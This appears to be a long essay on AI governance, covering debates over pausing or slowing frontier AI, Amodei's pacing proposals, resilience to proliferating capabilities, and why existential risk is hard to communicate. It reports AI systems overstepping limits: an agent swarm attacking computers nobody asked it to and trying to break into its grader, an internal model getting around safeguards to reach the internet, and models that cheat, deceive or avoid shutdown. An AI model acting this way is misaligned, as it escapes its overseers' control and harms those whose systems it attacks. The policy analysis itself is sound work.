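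Heninger replies that governments have held back whole industries without a war or a police state. The United States built almost no new nuclear plants for 45 years after 1978 because regulators kept tightening the rules until new plants no longer made economic sense, while the rest of the economy continued to grow. Heninger also expects progress in AI methods to slow sharply under a long ban, because money and talented people would go elsewhere. They would not necessarily go to countries with looser rules, since centers of innovation are hard to move. Russia and China approved covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective.

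A commenter on Belrose's essay adds that countries have mostly contained nuclear weapons without a global dictatorship. When a reader made the same point on Hanson's blog, the reply was that the materials for a bomb were far scarcer than those for AI and have stayed scarce. The means to train dangerous AI may not stay scarce, because Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

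The research restrictions proposed by Scher and colleagues would go beyond most earlier bans. In a 2000 encryption case, a US appeals court ruled that the Constitution protects computer code as speech. American law does allow one severe restriction on research, treating information about nuclear weapon design as secret as soon as someone produces it, even outside government. But few people need to know how to build a bomb, while many researchers and companies use AI training methods.

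Heninger's reply seems strong enough for a halt of a few years. Governments would need to inspect large data centers, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. The reply holds for a halt of several decades only if progress in chips and methods nearly stops. Heninger acknowledges that most global pauses in the historical record have lasted about 50 years, which is weak evidence on whether a ban could last for centuries.

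## Is a halt the right aim, or should AI be slowed or adapted to?

The United States and China could probably hold AI back for a few years if both wanted to. Many people who take the dangers seriously still think a halt is the wrong aim. Some want slower progress, so that safety work can keep up. Others expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do, and would focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand harmful uses of capabilities that are already widespread.

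### Stopping short of the threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that nobody knows how capable AI can become before the danger begins. If both claims are true, developers can't approach the threshold carefully, because they would find it only by crossing it, and slowing down would only delay that. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a ban to last forever, so as a way out of it they suggest making people smarter. Future researchers might then be able to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

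Critics can answer that developers learn from each generation of models how the last set of safeguards failed, and that engineers have made other dangerous machines safe by this kind of trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the method fails at the one point where it matters, because researchers can study only systems too weak to overpower them, and the first system strong enough to do so has to be safe on the first try. Nobody can test this claim without building such a system, so people who find it implausible and people who find it obvious have little evidence to persuade each other.

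The AI Futures Project recommends an early pause without claiming that disaster is certain. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. An American slowdown alone therefore can't provide enough time, so an international deal is probably necessary. The Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate hard for a deal such as Plan A. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development, but as slowly as they could without losing the race.

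If the leader in AI halted alone, China might use the time to catch up. Elliot Leavy raised this objection to a much milder proposal in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). Gan's model of a leader and a follower gives a rough idea of how quickly the lead would shrink. If the lead lasts 12 months after the halt, as in Gan's example, the leader loses about 42% of it in the first three months and 70% in the first six, because the follower catches up fastest while it has most to copy. Even a short pause would therefore be a real concession, though the leader could end it before losing the whole lead.

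A smaller US lead might even make a deal easier. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. But he concludes that the United States must also be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. The Project's pause relies more on reassurance. A government could do both by pausing its own companies while threatening a rival, but China might then not know whether to believe the reassurance or the threat.

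The prospects are modest either way. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. That month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which requires neither side to give anything up.

### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

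Dario Amodei thought a pause made little sense when campaigners first proposed one in 2023. He asked, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares such work to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models cheat, deceive and attack computers, which makes them worth studying. He believes one or two extra years of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

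Two events in 2026 persuaded Amodei that time was running out. First, AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

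His September essay proposes three steps, which need not come in strict order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have, so that others could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would help, because some of these agreements raise legal problems. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Training would continue throughout. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, without waiting for its rivals.

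The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, turns the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block its release or even its training. Companies would have to wait a proposed 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve later ones. The pacing rule would stop them from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security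 had improved to match.

Lifland supports the first three principles and welcomes the waiting period, though the Project's model predicts a delay of only months. The dispute is over the thresholds, because an official applying them has to decide whether a company's safety work has kept up with its AI model, and the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle such questions. The Project would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research, which an inspector can measure.

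### The interest of a company that sells AI

Amodei runs Anthropic, which profits from frontier models and went public in November 2026. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. When Amodei called for slower progress, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares. His proposals would require those rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already had.

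Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. Amodei models them on bank supervisors, who have power because the government can impose heavy fines. Without such backing, evaluators who earn a fraction of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf expects them to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

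The November essay answers part of this criticism by calling for legally required evaluators and tests, and for a government that can say no. It also includes demands that a company seeking only protection would have little reason to make. As quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they followed every rule.

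The commercial pressure is clearer in Anthropic's own practice. Its waiting period of 14 days is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the need to balance safety against investors' demand for new models. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI had delayed training in September after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a disadvantage against competitors. This disadvantage is a reason to distrust voluntary restraint, and it is why Amodei wants a law.

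### "Both infeasible and undesirable"

Amodei still rejects a halt because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The third reason is the most important, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Good safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but that doesn't mean they will work on systems more capable than the people who design them. Mowshowitz also attacks Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a race to the top, in which a leading company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that if even the best practices are inadequate, rivals will copy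 both the leader's speed and its inadequate safeguards.

Stefan Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026) he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A somewhat better model does not lead directly to military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, allies and logistics. And if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, it is unclear why the United States would still control it.

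Amodei qualified his position a week after the second essay, writing on December 6 that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that if a truly global and verifiable pause included China, "then yes, we should do it". International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports that he thought such a pause very unlikely, and especially unlikely to last long, but added that "we should try". Anthropic had set much the same conditions in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

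So Amodei no longer considers a global pause undesirable, only unlikely. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project has narrowed to what the United States should do first. The Project would pause and then negotiate, while Amodei expects a global slowdown to come about piecemeal. Democracies would regulate their own companies, while export controls, better security and action against distillation would hold China back far enough to make that feasible. China would also restrain itself somewhat, because AI threatens the Communist Party's control. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he calls this the more realistic scenario. It does not require an agreement with China, but it depends on export controls, which smugglers have already weakened.

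### Adapting to what will spread anyway

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI that both other positions assume. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners first had to rebuild them around electric motors. An AI system can improve overnight, but hospitals, banks and armies adopt it only as fast as they can change their procedures and learn to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it, and argue that people can keep control of a very capable system with ordinary precautions, such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic shutoffs.

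They expect attempts to restrict AI to a few trusted companies to fail as the cost of training falls, and to do harm in the meantime. If most software depends on two or three models, a flaw in one of them exposes everyone who relies on it at once. A model also can't reliably prevent its own misuse, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a shop or a fraudster. The recipient's spam filter and bank are better placed to stop the fraud, and they work no matter which model wrote the message. Resilience is also useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, whereas drastic restrictions would leave society worse off if the fear of superintelligence proved mistaken.

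The essay appeared before the acceleration that alarmed Amodei. Its claim is about adoption, so faster progress does not directly refute it. But the claim fits AI companies less well, because they can use a new model for AI research the day it is ready, without having to persuade customers or wait for a regulator. Amodei and the AI Futures Project fear this use most.

The premise that capabilities will spread has good support. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argues that existing rules assume dangerous AI will be large, visible and expensive. He says this may stop being true as models get smaller, developers hide them, users add abilities to them, training moves to scattered computers, and companies publish weights. He estimates that a model like Microsoft's small Phi-3 would cost about $83 to train in 2029.

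Kembery still sees a use for control, but he would shift it from large computing clusters to things such as who gets access to a model, how companies protect their secrets, and how governments can oversee scattered computing without invading people's privacy. He also describes a "slipstream effect": if frontier models begin to discover more efficient training methods, other developers will need less compute to reach dangerous capabilities. How fast those capabilities spread would then depend partly on how fast the leaders advance, so slowing the leaders would give society more time to adapt.

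### Software flaws in 2026

Cybersecurity is an early test of resilience, because attackers and defenders can both use AI to look for flaws in software. According to The Straits Times, the delay in training helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Parekh adds that the company's models found many of them. A rich company with such models can fix flaws quickly, but much of the world's software depends on a few volunteers who have no comparable staff or budget.

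Even a finished fix can help attackers until users install it, as Epoch's Firefox experiment showed. On this evidence, resilience in cybersecurity is possible but takes time and money. Having a strong model a few months before attackers do helps defenders a great deal, provided somebody pays for the fixes.

### When one success is enough

Defenders have less time against biological threats than against software threats. A software company can send a fix to a million computers in an afternoon, but a vaccine takes much longer to reach people. Chinese scientists published the genome of the covid virus in January 2020, and vaccine designers needed only days to respond. Western regulators did not authorize a fully tested vaccine until December, by which time about 1.5 million people had died. Factories then had to make billions of doses, and health workers had to persuade people to take them.

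Some defenses work even against a pathogen nobody has seen before. Cities can monitor sewage for unusual genetic material, building owners can filter the air, governments can stockpile good masks, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request. These measures would also help against natural epidemics, so they are worth having even if no terrorist ever uses AI to make a pathogen. But installing them widely would take years, while a new AI model can arrive in months.

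In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and gray ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need scarce uranium or plutonium, but physicists could not have known this before doing the research. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between sheets of glass.

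His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, the police can't reliably stop individuals, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause destruction for its own sake. Even excellent defenses may then fail. If defenders stop 99% of attacks, about ten in a thousand attempts will succeed, and the chance of stopping all thousand is about 0.004%. That failure rate might be tolerable for theft, but not for attacks that could each kill millions.

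Bostrom does not claim that such a technology exists, and his argument can't show that AI is one. It does show that resilience is enough only if people can survive repeated encounters with every capability that spreads. Society would have to keep any other capability from spreading. Bostrom thinks stopping technology in general is unrealistic, but he sees some use in delaying particular dangerous inventions and speeding up the ones that protect against them. His more drastic remedies, constant surveillance and strong global governance, have the dangers that Belrose describes.

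### Disagreements about facts and about values

Amodei and the AI Futures Project probably agree on the size of the American lead over China, but they disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei writes, according to Parekh, that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. He estimates that safety needs an extra year or two, while the Project estimates many years. If Amodei is right, the lead plus some pressure on China may just be enough, but if the Project is right, no plausible American lead would be. Both estimates rest mostly on judgment, because there is no agreed test for when alignment is good enough.

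Whether attack or defense has the advantage is also a factual question, but it has no single answer. In cybersecurity, researchers can track the balance by counting flaws, repairs and break-ins. In biology, they can't run the decisive experiment, so they have to reason from past epidemics and partial tests. There are no data on superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the concept describes anything that could escape ordinary control.

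Whether to delay AI depends partly on how people weigh the deaths it could prevent against the risk of extinction. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of 8.2 billion. Even if AI could prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would on average save more of the people now alive than it would let die if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction. For a one-year delay, this moral disagreement matters less than the factual question of whether delay reduces the risk at all. For a ten-year delay, the threshold is roughly 7 points, and people who agree on the facts could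 reasonably disagree about whether to wait.

They could also disagree about which disaster is worse. Suppose a unilateral pause made a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI 5 percentage points less likely and domination by an authoritarian state 20 points more likely. The pause would be worth it only to someone who considered the catastrophe more than four times as bad as the domination. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect uncontrolled AI to kill everyone, would choose the pause. Amodei gives much more weight to the danger of authoritarian domination, as do many people in Washington.

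Even with better forecasts, it would still be unclear who may take such risks on behalf of everyone else. Karpf objects to letting the industry shape its own rules, even if its leaders mean well. Amodei agrees that society must have a say in how people use AI, and counts time for public debate among the benefits of pacing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he illustrates how slowly political institutions act by comparing them to Treebeard, the slow, tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*.

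## Why is it hard to convince people of a harm that has not happened?

Elected governments are unlikely to make large sacrifices to stop or slow AI unless voters want them to, and voters would have to accept those sacrifices to avoid a disaster that nobody has seen. Psychologists have found several habits of thought that make such a danger hard to take seriously. People also have better reasons for doubt, since the evidence is indirect, experts disagree, a clear warning may never come, and many of those who warn about AI also profit from it.

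### Judging by memory

People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, cites research showing that many people who live on flood plains refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidized, and prepare for losses no greater than those of recent floods. Dams hold back the small floods, so people take fewer precautions, and the rare flood that gets through can do so much damage that the average yearly loss rises. Minor AI failures could mislead people in the same way if each successful repair made the next failure seem manageable.

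Nobody remembers a human extinction, and few people can connect one to their own lives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, contrast this with nuclear war. When the 1983 television film *The Day After* showed a nuclear attack on American cities, viewers had already seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Most people know of an AI takeover only from films such as *The Terminator*, which make it easy to picture but also easy to dismiss as fiction.

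### Death, growth and large numbers

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people avoid messages about their own death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs more firmly. On this view, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" attracts attention and then provokes rejection. Most of the evidence comes from other subjects, such as advertising and conversations about cancer, and the theory itself is in some doubt. In Many Labs 4, 21 laboratories tried to reproduce one of its classic experiments and found little or no effect. Messages about extinction did worst in Trippenbach and colleagues' own test, but that doesn't show that fear of death was the cause.

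The evidence that people underestimate exponential growth is firmer. Suppose an ability doubles every six months, so it grows from 1 to 4 in the first year. Someone who expects the same gain of 3 every year will predict 16 after five years, but the true figure is 1,024. Even educated people who know about this bias make the mistake. Forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development therefore feel unrealistic to many readers. Their doubt can still be reasonable, because most exponential trends eventually level off and nobody knows when this one will.

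People's concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of lives at risk. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which three groups said how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average offers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Similarly, when researchers raised the stated risk of death from drinking water about 600-fold, people offered only four times as much to remove it. One explanation is that people respond to a single mental picture, such as one exhausted bird, and hardly adjust for the number.

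### How bad people think extinction would be

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction destroys the whole future. He expected most people to disagree.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% or from 80% to 100%. Other groups answered altered versions of the question.

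| Version of the question | Britain: second step is worse | United States: second step is worse |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survivors would have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Most people apparently think of the victims first, and by that measure losing 80% of humanity is nearly as bad as losing everyone. More of them consider the lost future if the question mentions it or makes the deaths less vivid. Among 28 people who had made preventing existential catastrophes their main cause, 86% thought, without being reminded of the lost future, that the difference between losing 80% of humanity and losing everyone was worse than the difference between losing no one and losing 80%.

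This helps explain why the loss of all future generations matters more to many advocates than to other people. It can't explain indifference to AI risk, since the deaths of 80% of humanity would be reason enough to act. It also doesn't show that the majority is mistaken, because philosophers disagree about how much possible future people matter.

### A likely disaster that is not a priority

Many people already see some chance of human extinction, but not a high enough one to make preventing it society's top priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 that asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people how likely humans were to go extinct from any cause within about a century. The median answer was 5% among the Americans and 15% among the Chinese participants. But the Americans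 said the chance would have to reach 30%, and the Chinese participants 40%, before prevention became the top priority.

The answers also depended on whether people were comparing extinction with other issues. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63% of the Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. When another American group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

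Researchers tried to change this in two experiments. In one, some participants first considered a risk to a city of a million people, which made the stakes of extinction clearer. The probability of extinction they required before giving it top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the control group did. In the other, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do. Their priorities did not change either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the control group.

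An advocate can therefore convince people of how likely the harm is and still not get them to care about it more than their hospitals. Coleman and colleagues suggest that such priorities may be relatively fixed. Their participants also had reasonable grounds to hesitate that the surveys did not fully explore, such as doubt that anyone knows which measures would reduce the risk.

### Biases that favor the advocates

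The same research gives reasons to distrust frightening stories. Adding a detail to a prediction makes it less probable but often more convincing. Yudkowsky cites a 1982 experiment in which one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland, and their estimate was higher. A detailed account of how AI takes over the world can mislead readers in the same way.

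Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing opponents as biased, because every true idea that makes people uncomfortable will seem to them to fit some psychological error. Advocates can dismiss any skeptic as unable to face death, and skeptics can dismiss any advocate as having read too much science fiction, without either side giving evidence about how AI systems behave.

### No past frequency, and no agreement

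An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier trips. No such record exists for superintelligence, and the absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence of safety. Yudkowsky gives the example of an investment that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. It loses about $10 per round on average, yet an investor has an even chance of seeing only gains in the first 34 rounds.

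With no past cases to judge from, people turn to experts. In the largest survey of these experts, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered one version of the question. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

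Both sides can quote this survey, because 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) note that the researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. Most of the researchers wanted more work on reducing the risks, so the survey supports safety research much more clearly than it supports a halt.

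The figures also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Researchers asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave an even chance by 2047. Those asked the same about every *occupation* gave 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so a gap of almost 70 years suggests that many answers were not firm beliefs. Grace and colleagues point out that their participants are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the survey more broadly and reported critics' concern that speculation about the future draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labor rights.

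In a newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. To reduce accidental disagreement, they let participants read each other's reasons and revise their answers after each round. The experts on average saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from 18 of 24 types of risk if organizations and governments took no further measures. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. But we can infer little about extinction from these figures, because an event counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, which would include a very expensive cyberattack.

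Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, though the people it quotes define catastrophe differently. The estimates range from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's highest award with LeCun, says 10% to 20%. Research on overconfidence gives reason to doubt both extremes. Yudkowsky describes a study in which people answered questions about common causes of death. When they gave odds of at least a million to one that they were right, they were right only 90% of the time.

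### Why forecasters did not persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tested whether argument could narrow disagreement about such risks. In 2022 it held a tournament for 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. They debated in teams for months and could win prizes for persuasive explanations. At the end, the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

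The institute then brought together 22 people with more sharply opposed views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. They read each other's arguments and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was independent testers finding that an AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Neither side moved much toward the other during the project.

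Each group came to know the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. They disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The skeptics wanted strong evidence for the claim that humanity would soon meet an unprecedented end, while the worried group thought that creating something more intelligent than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise. They also disagreed about how soon AI might do harm, although their forecasts for the next thousand years were similar. The skeptics put the chance of AI severely harming humanity in that period at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

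In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The tournament's superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by the end of that year, and the AI specialists 8.6%. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, which weakens any reassurance based on slow progress. The result does not show whether a very capable AI would be hostile or hard to control.

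### Waiting for an alarm

People who find the evidence too weak may prefer to wait until the danger is obvious. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that this moment will never come. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. People looked to the others for a sign of danger, but the others were trying to look calm.

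A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than visible smoke, because most alarms are false. People still leave when it sounds because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expects signs of dangerous AI to be like smoke, with each one open to argument. When an AI beats people at some task, he expects many experts to conclude that the task was easier than they had thought.

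Even inventors have misjudged how close they were. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he produced one three years later. Yudkowsky concludes that a distant breakthrough and a near one can look much the same, even to experts. But if he is right, advocates can't use recent progress to show that disaster is close. The essay makes a stronger case for preparing early than for expecting disaster by any particular date.

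One reader replied that people obey fire alarms because schools train them to, so society could train itself to respond to a chosen warning sign. Another suggested asking researchers in advance what would alarm them. Governments could write such signs into law, but they would have to agree on them before anyone knew which company or country would show one first.

Events at AI companies in 2026 partly fit the essay. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning, two senior colleagues who were staying supported parts of it. Like an alarm, public agreement of this kind makes it easier for the next person to speak. OpenAI and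 Anthropic also paused some training, but OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on August 28, so people in the industry had recognized the danger without agreeing to stop.

### When prevention looks like a false alarm

People who act in time may get no credit, because a successful precaution removes the evidence that anyone needed it. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the usual example is the year 2000 problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been a hoax.

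They had some grounds for suspicion. Countries such as Italy and Russia had prepared much less and also had few serious failures. Programmers had found and fixed real faults, but some of the money was probably wasted, and nobody could tell from the quiet New Year how much. Yudkowsky quotes the writer Nassim Taleb, who makes a similar point that the costs of prevention are easy to compute, but it is hard to tell whether a measure worked or "just coincided with no particular accident".

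After a disaster, people make the opposite mistake and overestimate how likely it was. Yudkowsky describes an experiment, based on a real lawsuit, about a city that had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge for blockages that could cause a flood. Of the participants who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood was too unlikely to justify precautions. Of those who were also told that a flood had happened, 57% thought it had been so likely that the city was negligent. People may therefore not think a government reckless for ignoring AI risk until a disaster has happened.

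The paradox can also mislead advocates, who may treat every year without a disaster as proof that their warnings worked. The ozone treaty avoided this problem because scientists could measure the banned gases in the air and see them decline. AI developers can do something similar on a small scale by testing the same model with and without a safeguard. But if a worldwide halt succeeded, critics could always say that superintelligence would never have been built even without it.

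### Warnings that came early

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text in fairly fluent English but was far less capable than today's language models. It published only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to produce fake news, spam or abuse. Newspapers reported that the company had built an AI too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

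People who dispute later warnings now routinely cite the episode. Yet OpenAI had presented the delay as a precaution and an experiment in careful publication, and other researchers had to wait only nine months. OpenAI was also right about the kind of misuse to expect, but it came later, with better models, as the cases of AI-generated propaganda and phishing that Puri collected show.

A sensible precaution will often look unnecessary afterward. If a company delays releasing twenty AI models that each have a 5% chance of causing serious harm, it should expect about nineteen of the delays to look like false alarms. The public can judge this record fairly only if the company states the probability beforehand. If it only calls each model dangerous, people will reasonably stop listening to its warnings.

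Some early warnings were wrong about timing. Yudkowsky admits in the 2008 paper that he once put a 90% chance on someone developing artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. He calls this estimate "complete gibberish". The error is a reason to be skeptical of precise dates from advocates, including the confident ones they give now, but it has less bearing on whether superintelligence would be dangerous whenever it came.

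### When to distrust the messenger

Critics make two charges against companies that both sell AI and warn about it. The first is that the warnings are hype, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful and so worth investing in. The second is that the companies seek regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with free open-source models. Karpf's criticism of Amodei is a recent version of this charge.

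A warning should change people's minds less if the speaker would probably have given it even without the danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. If a company would issue a warning with 80% probability when the danger is real and 60% when it is not, the warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 13%. If an employee would resign in protest with 20% probability when the danger is real and 5% when it is not, the resignation should raise the estimate from 10% to about 31%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a warning should count for more when the speaker gives something up to make it.

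By this standard, the warnings of 2026 are mixed evidence. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, stayed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation approaching $2 trillion, and such statements could embarrass it, so they don't look like ordinary marketing. But Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety and probably attracts people who are already worried, so agreement among these three colleagues is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent people.

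People have more reason to distrust an AI company's proposed rules than its warnings of danger. A company may sincerely fear its own technology and still favor rules that burden its rivals more. People can accept its test results, ask outsiders to repeat them, and still reject the law it proposes. They should be just as suspicious of reassurance. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have also argued that more capable models usually follow instructions better, so safety and commercial success need not conflict. That belief is equally convenient for them. Researchers with no stake in any AI company are the most useful sources, although many AI experts work for one or hope to.

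### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

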